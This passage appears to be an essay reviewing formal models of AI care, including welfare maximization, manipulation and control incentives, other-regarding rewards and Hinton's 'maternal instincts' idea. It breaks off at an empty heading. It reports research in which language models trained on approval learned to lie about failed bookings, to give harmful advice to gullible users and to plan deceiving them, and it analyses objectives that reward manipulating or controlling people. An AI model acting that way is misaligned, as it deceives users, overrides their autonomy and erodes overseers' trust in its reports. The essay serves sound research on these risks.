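# Formal models of care without control: empowerment, assistance games and other-regarding rewards

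## What would it mean to write care down as an objective?

Formal models of care are attempts to state in mathematics what a good carer is trying to do for someone weaker. They come from cognitive scientists, who want to explain how people look after children, patients and ageing parents, and from AI researchers, who want machines that can help people without taking over their lives. Both groups work with *objectives*. An objective is a rule that gives every course of events a score, and an agent with that objective picks whatever it expects to score highest. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik gives the standard examples from AI, which are points in an Atari game and games won at chess. The designer sets the score and the machine finds its own way of raising it. This is convenient for chess but worrying for care, because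 a machine could raise its score in ways no decent carer would use.

### Three things a carer may be after

Anyone who wants to score care must first define it. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of an issue of *Dædalus* on caregiving, Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) describe care as unequal, since the carer has resources that the cared-for person lacks. The carer gives some of them away because the other person lacks them, and expects nothing back. A paid nurse still fits, they argue, since the wages usually come from someone other than the patient. This separates care from trade, where two independent parties each get something. It also separates care from power relations such as that of master and servant, which are unequal too, but in which the weaker person serves the stronger.

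The carer's aim varies more. A carer may aim at the person's objective good, as when feeding an infant or giving an old man his medication. Or the carer may aim at what the person takes to be in their own interest, which can differ. Gopnik and colleagues ask what to do about a parent who is determined to eat food that is bad for him, or to stay in a house that is no longer safe. The carer may also aim at autonomy, as in their examples of adolescence and illness, and supply enough resources for the person to pursue their own goals, whatever those are.

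In an earlier essay, *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, Gopnik (2023) warned that caring for someone involves more than adding that person's goals to one's own. The carer helps despite seeing that the two sets of goals differ and may conflict. Gopnik adds that a carer has both some authority over the person and a duty to respect their independence, and calls the balance delicate. A mathematical objective for care has to set that balance, even if its designer never thought about it.

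### A glass of water

The standard tools for such objectives are easiest to see in a small example. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a toy world in which Anna may become thirsty and ask for water, and a carer has two time steps in which to bring it. The carer is the *agent*, the one who chooses. The *state* is whatever matters for what happens next: whether Anna has asked, how much time is left, and whether the water is clean or poisoned. The carer's possible *actions* are to give Anna the water, swap it for fresh, or get on with a task of its own, which Balogh suggests thinking of as a video game. After each action the world moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the carer collects a *reward*, which is a number. Serving Anna clean water earns 3, a token of thanks, and playing the game earns some other amount. A *policy* is a rule that determines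 which action the agent takes in each situation.

A model with these parts is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend on the present state, not on how the agent got there. Solving the model means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Balogh multiplies rewards by 0.95 for each step of delay.

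Suppose Anna has just asked for water, no other request is coming, and the game gives a reward of 2 per step. Fetching the water and then playing is worth 3 + 0.95 × 2 = 4.9. Playing for both steps while she goes thirsty is worth 2 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.9, so the best policy fetches the water. If the game's reward is 4 instead, the two totals become 6.8 and 7.8, and the best policy leaves Anna thirsty, even though the carer's reward for fetching her water is still 3.

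Thanks are therefore a weak basis for care. Balogh proves that if neither an agent's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the recipient, even through thanks, then swapping the labels that mark which outcomes harm her leaves the agent's learned behaviour exactly the same. Concern for Anna therefore has to be introduced through the objective or the inputs.

The carer in this toy world sees the whole state, which real carers don't. When Anna gets up and looks towards the tap, she may want someone to bring her a drink, or she may be on her way to get one. A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, hides part of the state, so the agent has to act on probabilities. Suppose the carer thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants the drink brought. The reward for bringing it is 3 if she does and −4 if she doesn't, since she dislikes fuss. Bringing it unasked therefore yields 0.7 × 3 − 0.3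 × 4 = 0.9 on average. Asking first subtracts 0.5 for the bother, but the carer then brings the drink only if she wants it, so the average is 0.7 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.6. The best policy is therefore to ask first, even though the model has no rule about politeness.

### Three aims, three scores

Anna is eighty. Her doctor wants her to drink more water, but she would much rather have a sherry. On most days she can walk to the kitchen if nobody hurries her. With these details, each of the three aims gives a different function to use in the same formal framework.

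A carer that aims at the person's objective good is rewarded for her health, measured by fluids taken and falls avoided. Her opinion matters only if it affects those measures. The best policy is to bring her water and probably to keep her in the chair. This is called *welfare maximization* when the reward is a measured or estimated level of the person's welfare.

A carer that aims at what Anna wants collects reward according to her own preferences, and brings the sherry. But nobody can give the carer those preferences as a finished function. They are a hidden part of the state, which the carer has to infer from what Anna says and does. An assistance game is the formal version of this situation. Anna also may not have one consistent set of preferences. Gopnik points out that people often pursue what they would rather not want, and gives the example of doomscrolling when she would prefer to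 be writing.

If the objective is autonomy, the reward depends on what Anna is able to bring about, not on whether she gets the drink or enjoys it. The best policy might be to walk beside her to the kitchen, or to move the glasses to a lower shelf and then let her get the drink herself. Researchers have tried to measure this ability as *empowerment*, which is roughly how much influence a person's actions have over their future, and as the person's success later, after the carer has gone.

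All three are recognisably care, and a designer who asks for "an AI that cares" has not yet chosen between them. The designer could combine them using weights, but whether Anna gets her sherry would then depend on the weights.

### Incentives belong to the objective

It is more useful to look for the danger of a controlling machine in the score it maximises than in its temperament. An objective has a *manipulation incentive* if the carer's best expected score drops when policies that manipulate the person are ruled out. Manipulation here means changing what the person wants, believes or reports, by means the person would not endorse.

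Suppose that at each step in the water world there is an even chance that Anna asks for water. The carer always serves her at once for 3 points and otherwise plays the game for 1 point, so it averages 2 points a step. Now suppose the carer can also remark that Anna looks parched, an action that Balogh's world does not contain. The remark carries no penalty and raises the chance of a request to 90%, so the average rises to 2.8. An objective that rewards thanks therefore also rewards making Anna feel thirsty, and the carer could discover this through a decent search, without any ill will.

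A *control incentive* is the same kind of property. It means the carer scores higher by deciding outcomes for the person or restricting what the person can do. If the score falls whenever Anna spills something and never rises when she pours for herself, the carer scores higher by locking the kitchen than by leaving it open.

*Paternalism* in an objective is a control incentive in which overriding a person's choice raises the score because the score counts that person's own good. Locking up the sherry to protect Anna's liver is paternalistic, while locking the kitchen to stop her interrupting the game is plain control. The distinction matters because a carer with no selfish rewards can still be paternalistic.

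*Enfeeblement* is the loss of a person's own abilities through too much help. An objective rewards it when the best policy leaves the person less able to manage alone than a less helpful policy would have. Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note in a symposium abstract, *The cognitive science of caregiving*, that serving a learner's immediate wants can undermine the learner's autonomy. If each glass of water the carer fetched cut Anna's chance of managing the walk by one percent of its current value, seventy glasses would roughly halve that chance, but a score that counted only water drunk would not fall.

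Under these definitions, a system can have an incentive to manipulate people without ever doing so, since it may never discover the manipulative policy or may lack the means to carry it out. This is less reassuring as systems get better at searching. A control incentive is also not automatically a fault. The same symposium includes work on how children come to understand carers who block a dangerous goal for the child's own sake, and nobody would object to a carer who knocked the poisoned glass out of Anna's hand. The concern is how far the incentive extends once the emergency is over.

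### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued publicly for building care into AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any smart AI agent would soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He said that trying to dominate such systems was the wrong response and that developers should instead give them "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). His precedent was a mother controlled by her baby, which he called the only model available of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one.

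Hinton repeated the idea in Toronto in spring 2026, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, and again that October in his Gödel Lecture in Vienna, which Balogh takes as a starting point. In September, between the two talks, he said that AI systems care mainly about whatever goal people give them, and not about people's well-being, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He thought that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often "take control away from us", because that is how to get things done. This is a control incentive, and Hinton evidently does not think benevolence removes it.

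Hinton has never claimed to know how to build maternal instincts into AI. In August 2025 he said it was not clear to him how to do it technically (Fanatical Futurist, 2025), and when an interviewer asked that November whether work had begun, he answered "Not really" (quoted in Balogh). He seems to have become less sure that an AI's care would last. Late in 2025 he was arguing that an AI mother able to rewrite its own code would decline to switch off its care, because it would care what happened to the baby. By October 2026, at a festival in Tenerife, he was asking whether such a disposition could last in a system that can modify itself, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). In November he told Channel 4 News that far too little effort was going into how people can share the planet with superintelligent AI, according to Kennedy's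 *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026).

Before asking whether a maternal instinct would last, we need to specify which instinct we mean. In the late-2025 interview, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton says that evolution made mothers unable to bear the sound of their baby crying, rewarded them for being nice to the baby, and made them genuinely care about it. Written down formally, these are three different objectives. If a score drops when the baby cries, the mother can raise it again equally well by giving the baby milk or a sedative. A score for being nice measures the mother's conduct but not its effect on the child. Genuine care is the objective people want, but the phrase doesn't specify whether she cares about the child's health, its wishes or its independence.

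The precedent is also weaker on control than it first looks, because a baby can summon its mother, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and when it goes out. That is right for a baby but would be paternalism if applied to adults. For Gopnik, the morality of being a parent lies in turning a creature who cannot make its own decisions into one who can. Hinton's picture of people as the babies doesn't include growing up, though perhaps that is too much to expect of an analogy. Boran (2026), in *AI's ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects to the dated view of motherhood and asks for governance and accountability instead. She also recalls a different image from Hinton's Las Vegas appearance, in which a superintelligence handles people as an adult handles a three-year-old, by bribing them with sweets, which a devoted mother can also do.

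Balogh gives one concrete answer to what to build in. The network gets a fixed list of harms, graded by what happens to the recipient: 1 for relief or no harm, 0.2 for a request left unserved, and 0 for poisoning. It learns to grade each action by the harm it can still avoid afterwards, and a veto then rules out any action graded below one half whenever a better one exists. No amount of reward from the video game can override the veto. In tests, networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. That is a real result for preventing neglect, though in a very small world. But the list doesn't cover talking Anna into a request, or bringing her a glass that she would have liked to fetch herself.

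An objective for care must therefore pass two tests. First, the best policy under it must help the person. Harmlessness is not enough, because a carer can avoid manipulating anyone by doing nothing. Second, the objective must create no incentive for manipulation or control, so that the carer gains nothing by influencing Anna's wishes or running her life for her. Welfare maximization, the most obvious candidate, easily passes the first test.

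## Why does maximizing someone's welfare reward manipulation and control?

Welfare maximization fails the second test, and its formula already shows why. Write W(s) for the person's welfare score in state s. Over T steps, the carer picks the policy with the highest expected value of

W(s₁) + W(s₂) + … + W(s_T).

The formula includes only states, not who brought them about, although it looks like a fair rendering of "do what is best for her". It also treats W as fixed. In practice W depends on what the person wants, and a carer who spends all day with someone can change what they want.

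### Taking the choice away

Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 to the person and a bad one 0. She gets the good outcome with probability p if she acts for herself and with probability q if the carer takes over. A carer rewarded for her expected welfare therefore gains q − p by taking over whenever it is more reliable than she is. If Anna fetches her own water safely 90 times in 100 and the carer does so 99 times in 100, the carer gains 0.09 per trip by keeping her in the chair and fetching the water itself.

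The carer doesn't need to value control for this to happen. It would leave the choice to Anna if she were the better judge, for instance if only she knew which drink she wanted. But that protection weakens as the carer learns her tastes, so a carer that maximizes welfare becomes less deferential and more controlling as it gets better at its job. Hinton's worry about a benevolent superintelligence fits this pattern.

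### Changing what the person wants

The carer can also raise the score by changing what Anna wants. Suppose she values sherry at 1 and tea at 0.2, and the carer can get sherry only half the time but can always get tea. Trying for sherry scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average and bringing tea scores 0.2, so the best the carer can do is 0.5. If it first persuades her to value tea at 1, bringing tea scores 1 by her new values. By her original values, tea still scores 0.2, compared with the average of 0.5 she would have got from a carer that kept trying for sherry.

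Even if persuading Anna takes one step out of T, persuading her and then bringing tea scores T − 1, while bringing sherry scores 0.5T, so persuasion scores higher whenever T is greater than 2. Over ten steps it scores 9 against 5, although those nine cups of tea are worth only 1.8 by Anna's old wants.

People can come to like tea without being manipulated, but the carer's gain doesn't depend on how the change came about. The carer gains as much from lying to her about a sherry shortage as from making her a good cup of tea, if both leave her equally fond of tea.

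### Whose wants should the score use?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this problem. Instead of the single reward function of an ordinary MDP, its *dynamic reward MDP* has one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the carer's actions can move the person between these states. The same event can then receive different rewards depending on which state's reward function is used, and the designer has to choose one.

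In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob doesn't want it, but it turns him into a believer, so each later exposure scores +100. If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, its total score is zero after two exposures and positive from the third. Bob would want the system never to do this before he was converted and always to do it afterwards, so no policy is best by both standards.

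Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every best policy under it makes the person's wants develop differently than they would if the carer did nothing. They examine eight candidate objectives, which the table applies to ten steps of sherry and tea. The table assumes that Anna's wants don't change unless someone influences them, and that doing nothing scores 0.

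| Objective | Whose wants do the scoring | Best policy for Anna | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each moment | Persuade her, then bring tea | Rewards influence that pays off in time |
| Final | Hers at the end, applied to everything | Tea, with persuasion at any point | Earlier wants count for nothing |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Sherry | Locks in early wants, good or bad |
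| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the carer | Sherry | Gives up on helping her wants improve |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, but the carer may not alter their development | Sherry | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Sherry | Cannot plan, and can still reward quick tricks |
| Privileged | A set the designer declares correct | Sherry or tea, depending on the set | Somebody has to declare it |
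| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Either drink, without persuasion | Often permits only doing nothing |

Scoring the carer by Anna's final wants permits the most manipulation. The carer can bring her nine unwanted cups of tea and still score well by talking her round at the last moment, because every cup is scored by what she wants at the end. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective. Raters compare finished answers, so they judge the model after it has had a chance to persuade them.

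Scoring by initial wants is less safe than the table makes it look. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wants, the best policy keeps him one, and pulls him back if he drifts away. Scoring by initial wants can even reward changing what a person wants. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he hates it once he is. The best policy by his original wants still keeps him writing, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new ones.

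A carer that plans less far ahead might have less reason to manipulate, and a theorem in the same paper gives this some support. Suppose there are two possible sets of wants, and the carer can move the person from one to the other but not back. If the long-run average score after the move beats the best average without it by any fixed margin, then scoring by current wants rewards the move over a long enough horizon, because persuasion lowers the score only once and the gain continues. A short horizon removes this incentive but creates others. For example, clickbait raises the score immediately, and the user's loss of trust comes too late to count.

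ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious of the eight. It allows only policies that are unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name), meaning they do at least as well as inaction by every set of wants the person could come to have. Among those policies, the carer must choose one that it can't improve for one set of wants without making it worse for another. Only inaction passes for Bob. If Anna could become someone who detested being waited on, that alone would rule out both drinks.

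Carroll and colleagues examined only eight objectives, in toy examples, so their results don't prove that a good objective is impossible. But they also give a reason to expect trouble with other objectives. The influence in Bob's example can look welcome if the story changes and the numbers stay the same, so an objective that uses only those numbers can't separate therapy from indoctrination. It would also need information about the means of influence, or about what kinds of change the person would accept.

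### What language models learn from approval

The arguments so far concern incentives, not what machines learn to do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training leads to manipulation, using approval as the score. Developers can't measure a user's welfare directly, but they can count thumbs-up ratings.

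The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. They put it in four kinds of simulated conversation: therapy-style talk, trip booking, advice about a risky choice, and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then ran new conversations with the updated model.

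Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model began to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool themselves, and those who heard about the failure tended to give bad ratings. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

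In those runs every simulated user was easy to exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers made most of the therapy users independent-minded and a few gullible. Even when just 2% were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background details. It encouraged harmful behaviour only with them and gave everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this model scored no worse than the original.

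The obvious fixes didn't work well. Safety examples made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task it replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking.

When the researchers let a trained model reason on a hidden scratchpad, it almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often planned to deceive users for the users' own good. The researchers point out that such reasoning may not reflect what drives the output. Still, the result suggests that a machine's professed concern for someone is weak evidence about what its training rewarded.

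These users were simulated, and the researchers had built in the exploitable ratings. The experiment therefore shows that training can find manipulation where ratings reward it, but not how often real people give such ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that in *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or in which the user handed over decisions that depended on their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

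In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or judgements and there were signs of harm, often including regret, but it was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs. People give lower ratings when they notice the harm, and it is hard for them to notice that their own beliefs are false.

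Current training doesn't necessarily push hard towards such behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, the kind of model that supplies the reward in training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant. Selecting the replies it scored highest, from up to 32 per prompt, didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much. The users' ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a less accommodating reply.

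### Comfort and truth in dementia care

Approval is a crude measure of welfare, and a carer might do better by watching how the person is. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a dialogue agent for dementia care on this principle. A language model simulates the patient, producing speech along with behaviour such as frowning, crying or pushing the caregiver away. Fixed rules turn these signs into distress and resistance levels, each from 0 to 3. After each turn, the agent's reward is the drop in each level.

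Every scenario combines a care task with a factual conflict. The patient may insist that she has already taken her pills, or search for a relative who has died. The agent's instructions offer ten strategies, most of them from the clinical literature. They include gentle correction and "therapeutic fibbing", which means softening the facts to relieve acute distress. The reward doesn't depend on which strategy the agent uses.

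Suppose a woman at distress level 3 believes that her late husband is at work and wants to know why he isn't home. Agreeing that he must have been held up would calm her to level 0, while talking about him gently and honestly would get her only to level 1. The untruth earns 3 points and the honest talk 2, so this part of the reward creates an incentive to manipulate her if she is someone who would object to being lied to. Many carers would also tell her that he had been held up, and they may be right, but they would be weighing her distress against her claim to the truth, which the distress score leaves out.

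Song and colleagues supplement that score with a judge model and a safety veto. The judge model grades each whole conversation and deducts 3 points for affirming a false claim, unless the patient is in severe distress and the fib doesn't compromise safety, as with the one about the husband. The safety veto applies a flat penalty to any conversation in which the agent approves a dangerous plan or coerces a patient who is already upset.

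On 200 new scenarios, the trained agent scored 0.82 for quality of care, against 0.74 for the best rival training method and 0.66 for GPT-5.4 without special training. It broke the safety rules in 2.1% of conversations, compared with 7.6% for the rival method and 22.4% for the same base model before training. Ten human annotators, six of them caregivers, also preferred its conversations. So on these measures, training on a simulated patient's state works. The study doesn't show whether the agent learned to lie or to be honest, because the evaluation accepts compassionate fibs and Song and colleagues don't report how often the agent fibbed. They intend the agent as a practice partner for student caregivers and rule out clinical use.

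The resistance score may reward control, because a verbal refusal puts the patient at level 2 and the agent gains when she stops refusing. The judge's rubric for the final turns also gives two points if the patient accepts the care and none if she refuses it. This makes sense when a confused person needs her pills, but someone with dementia may also refuse a bath because she doesn't want one, and these scores count that refusal as a symptom. The rubric does give credit for respectfully postponing the task, and the veto punishes coercion, so the agent has reason to persuade her gently or wait.

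### Would a better measure of welfare solve the problem?

A defender of welfare maximization can reply that these are all bad measures of welfare, since approval and calm are not the same as living well. Losing independence and being deceived are bad for people, so a correct measure, taken over a whole life, would count both as losses. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, similarly attributes flattery to preference labels that reward short-term affirmation over users' long-term interests.

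*RLHS* (2025) provides evidence for this reply. Researchers trained a language model on immediate ratings in a simulated marketplace. Satisfaction rose while the real value to customers fell below zero, because the model made false claims, such as that a product had 8K resolution. When the ratings came after a simulation of what happened next, the model told the truth about what the product lacked, and customers did better. But this works because buyers find out that the screen isn't 8K. Most of the Claude users who had visibly adopted false beliefs kept them, so asking them later wouldn't have helped. A sufficiently persuasive carer can also shape the later verdict, as in the case of the nine cups of tea.

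We can add autonomy to the score directly. If fetching her own drink is worth an extra c to Anna, the carer takes over only if q − p is greater than c. With c = 0.3, walking to the kitchen herself scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, against 0.99 for the carer taking over, so the carer lets her fetch it. This is an improvement, but c shouldn't be infinite, or the carer would let her drink from the poisoned glass.

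However, the carer may also be able to change c. If it persuades Anna to value being looked after as much as she once valued independence, taking over scores 0.99 + 0.3 = 1.29, which restores the earlier gain of 0.09. The welfarist could insist that autonomy is good for Anna whatever she comes to think. This holds c constant, but it is a privileged standard of the kind in the table, and someone has to define it. A careless definition would count Anna as autonomous when she picks between two drinks that the carer has chosen for her.

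Another option is to keep welfare as the target but restrict the means. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sketch a system that maximises its estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that respect limits on how it may change them. One limits conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values. Another requires that the person, looking back from the end, should endorse what happened. The second limit alone wouldn't protect Anna, because once she has come to prefer tea, she may well endorse the persuasion. Kanwal and Tran also want bounds on manipulation, which would have to provide most of her protection.

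Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that if a very capable carer maximised a welfare measure without such limits, the measure would need to be impractically accurate. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which, like the welfare formula, score outcomes and ignore how the agent produced them. In their model, the agent receives a fixed approximation of the designer's true preferences and knows its environment well enough to find the policy that is best by that approximation. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe, meaning a result worse than an agent acting in complete ignorance could achieve. To avoid this, the approximation would have to contain a huge amount of information about the true preferences, and the designer would have to supply at least that many bits.

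The argument assumes that most possible outcomes are nearly worthless to people, so that pursuing the wrong target skilfully is much worse than pursuing it badly. Someone who thinks that good outcomes are common can reject it. The argument also doesn't rule out a modest carer that fetches water, since Marklund and colleagues show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. It does count against giving a very capable carer a fixed welfare score and trusting that the score includes everything that matters. The welfarist may be right that a perfect measure would let Anna keep her walk to the kitchen, but the designer would have to get that measure right before the carer began to maximise it.

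## Does adding another's reward to an agent's own produce care?

A carer that maximizes someone's welfare has no other work to do. Most machines around people will have some, because somebody built them to clean floors or sort parcels. The simplest way to make such an agent care is to keep its own reward and add the other person's:

total = own reward + w × estimated reward of the other.

The added term is an *other-regarding reward*, and the weight w sets how much it counts. At w = 0 the agent is indifferent to Anna, and at w = 1 it values a point for her as much as a point for itself. As w grows beyond 1, the agent's own task matters less, and the objective approaches welfare maximization.

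### How large should the weight be?

Suppose that the carer loses 10 units of its own reward by fetching Anna's water and spares her 3 units of harm. If w is the weight it gives to her harm, fetching changes its total by 3w − 10, so it helps only if w is greater than 10/3. A carer that counts her as much as itself (w = 1) lets her go thirsty. A designer picked the carer's reward for the machine's task, and nothing ties those units to the scale of Anna's thirst. The same choice might be fair between two people with 10 and 3 units of real good at stake, because those units would be comparable.

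The weight w has to exceed the carer's loss divided by the harm to Anna, so a more valuable task requires a larger weight. If the task becomes worth 100 units, w has to be above 33. A carer whose weight on Anna stays the same could therefore pass every test of its kindness and then neglect her when given a more rewarding task.

Setting w very high brings back the control incentive. If the carer is idle, a trip to the kitchen lowers its own score by only 1 unit, while failing to get water still lowers Anna's by 3. With the earlier odds of 90 safe trips in 100 for Anna and 99 for the carer, taking over raises her expected score by 0.09 × 3 = 0.27. This changes the carer's total by 0.27w − 1, so it takes over once w passes 3.7. The carer will both help when it is busy and she needs it, and leave her alone when it is idle and she can manage, only if w is between 3.33 and 3.7. If its work were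 worth 12 units instead of 10, no weight would produce both behaviours.

### Is it enough to notice distress?

Perhaps an agent that could see someone's trouble would help even without the other's reward added to its own. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* with agents whose only goal is homeostasis, which here means keeping their own energy at a healthy level. An agent's *drive* measures how far its energy is from that level, and its reward is how much its drive falls.

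The simplest of their three environments copies experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes some to the Partner, which can't act. If an agent gets no food in a step, its energy has a 10% chance of dropping from high to low. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. The first had only its own drive. The second could also see the Partner's energy. The third couldn't see the Partner's energy, but its drive included half of the Partner's drive: D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner). The fourth could see the Partner's energy and had this combined drive.

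Over 20 training runs, Possessors without the coupling rarely kept both agents fed for long, even when they could see the Partner's energy. Possessors with the coupling kept both agents fed. Those that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often, while those that could were better at passing it when the Partner's energy was low.

An agent's drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high, a difference of roughly 2.94. A well-fed Possessor that passes food instead of eating it runs a 10% risk of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. If the Partner is hungry, the Possessor gains half of 2.94, or 1.47, by passing the food with the coupling, and nothing without it. When both are hungry, the Possessor gains 2.94 by eating and only 1.47 by passing, so a Possessor that looks one step ahead feeds itself first.

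The pattern held in a short corridor, where the Possessor had to carry food from one end to the other. It also held in an open field, where both agents could move and an accident could leave either one immobile until the other fed it.

An agent with no coupling is like the indifferent learner in Balogh's theorem. Its objective doesn't include what harms Anna, so the gradient that training follows can't include it either. In one test, such a carer could see that Anna was thirsty but still left requests unserved at a rate of 0.354 per step. It rarely poisoned anyone, but only because it rarely gave anyone water. Balogh adds that the theorem doesn't rule out care arising from richer training, or show that what a large language model knows about care has no effect.

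Coupling also removes the incentive to make Anna thirsty that the token of thanks created. If the carer raises her drive by 2, coupling at half weight lowers the carer's reward by 1 point. Relieving her a step later restores that point, slightly discounted, so the carer can't gain by creating a need and then meeting it.

### Standing in the other's place

In these first experiments, the simulator passed the Partner's drive directly to the Possessor. A real carer has to estimate how someone is doing, and an early proposal was for the agent to imagine being the other. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) builds on Q-learning, a method by which an agent learns how valuable each action is in each situation. The agent also imagines swapping places with the other and estimates how valuable that situation would be to it. It then takes a weighted average of this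 value and its own, with the weight on its own set by a selfishness parameter between 0 and 1. A selfishness of 0.5 corresponds roughly to w = 1, and 0.25 to w = 3.

In one test a robot shared a room with a cat, and either could injure the other in a collision. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often. They also took longer to learn how to survive, partly because an injured cat left the room, which removed the only danger. In another test a robot and a human collected batteries, and each battery was worth less to the one who collected it than their previous one. The shares were most equal at a selfishness of 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with less than the human.

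This algorithm implements the golden rule. It works for injuries, which are bad for most bodies, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that being plugged into a wall socket may be rewarding for a robot but not for a cat. They mention a "platinum rule", treating others as *they* would want to be treated, and say that following it might require learning other agents' rewards.

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) goes some way towards this. Someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a liquorice-eater's pleasure by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. Similarly, a neural network changes the other's situation as little as it can so that the learning agent would do what the other did. The agent then values the changed situation by its own standards.

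Senadeera and colleagues tried this in small grid games. In some, the learning agent could open a door for another agent at a small disadvantage to itself. It usually did, although it could win without opening the door. In others, it could earn points by harming the other agent, and it did so less often than a selfish agent did.

The method only works if the two agents have comparable likes and dislikes, and it needs a new network for each agent it models. Inferring what somebody wants by matching their behaviour can also give the wrong answer. In one layout, the network sometimes represented the door button as food because the other agent kept heading for the door just behind it. The estimates are also on the learning agent's own scale, which makes them easy to add up but assumes that Anna enjoys her sherry about as much as the carer enjoys whatever the carer treats as its equivalent.

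### Learning about others from one's own rewards

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses the same idea with several agents that learn at the same time. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. During training it can see the other agents' observations and actions but not their rewards, so it applies its own reward predictor to what they observe and do.

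The estimates feed into a social term. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average outcome rises. An inequity-averse agent loses points for being either behind or ahead of the others. Mohamed and colleagues also tried a term that fixes the ratio between an agent's own outcome and everyone else's.

In the Escape Room game, a door opens for five agents only if at least three pull a lever at once. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point and each agent at the open door gets 10, so with three pulling and two leaving, the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Ordinary learners never pull, since pulling only benefits others. Benevolent agents with self-referenced estimates reached 17, because they had learned the value of an open door from their own exits. But the same three agents pulled the lever every time, and each lost a point per episode. When the agents also kept a record of who had gained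 in past episodes, they shared the losses more evenly, but the total fell by about a quarter.

Adding up rewards does little to determine who should make the sacrifices. In Clean Up, where apples stop growing unless someone cleans a river, benevolent agents that could see each other's true rewards harvested the most apples (1,530), but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got nothing. Inequity-averse agents using estimates of those rewards shared the apples and the work almost equally, but harvested about 12% less.

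Inequity aversion is still a poor basis for care. If Anna has 5 points and the carer has 2, the carer can avoid the penalty for being behind by reducing her score to 2. Something like this happened in Commons Harvest, a game in which agents could fire a penalty beam at each other. Inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or shot at one another.

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes an "intrinsic kindness" that drops the agent's own reward and maximizes the reward functions of everyone the agent knows, for all time. The machine then has no task of its own that could outweigh Anna's reward, but other people's rewards still can. If something raises eight other people's rewards by half a unit each and lowers hers by 3, the total rises by 1.

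Hewson proposes training a language model by swapping the names in a conversation. The model would then predict the user's response as if it were the user, and learn from the reward the user would have received. The method assumes that people's rewards resemble the model's own. Hewson reports no experiments and does not explain how the model would infer anyone's actual rewards.

### When the other wants something else

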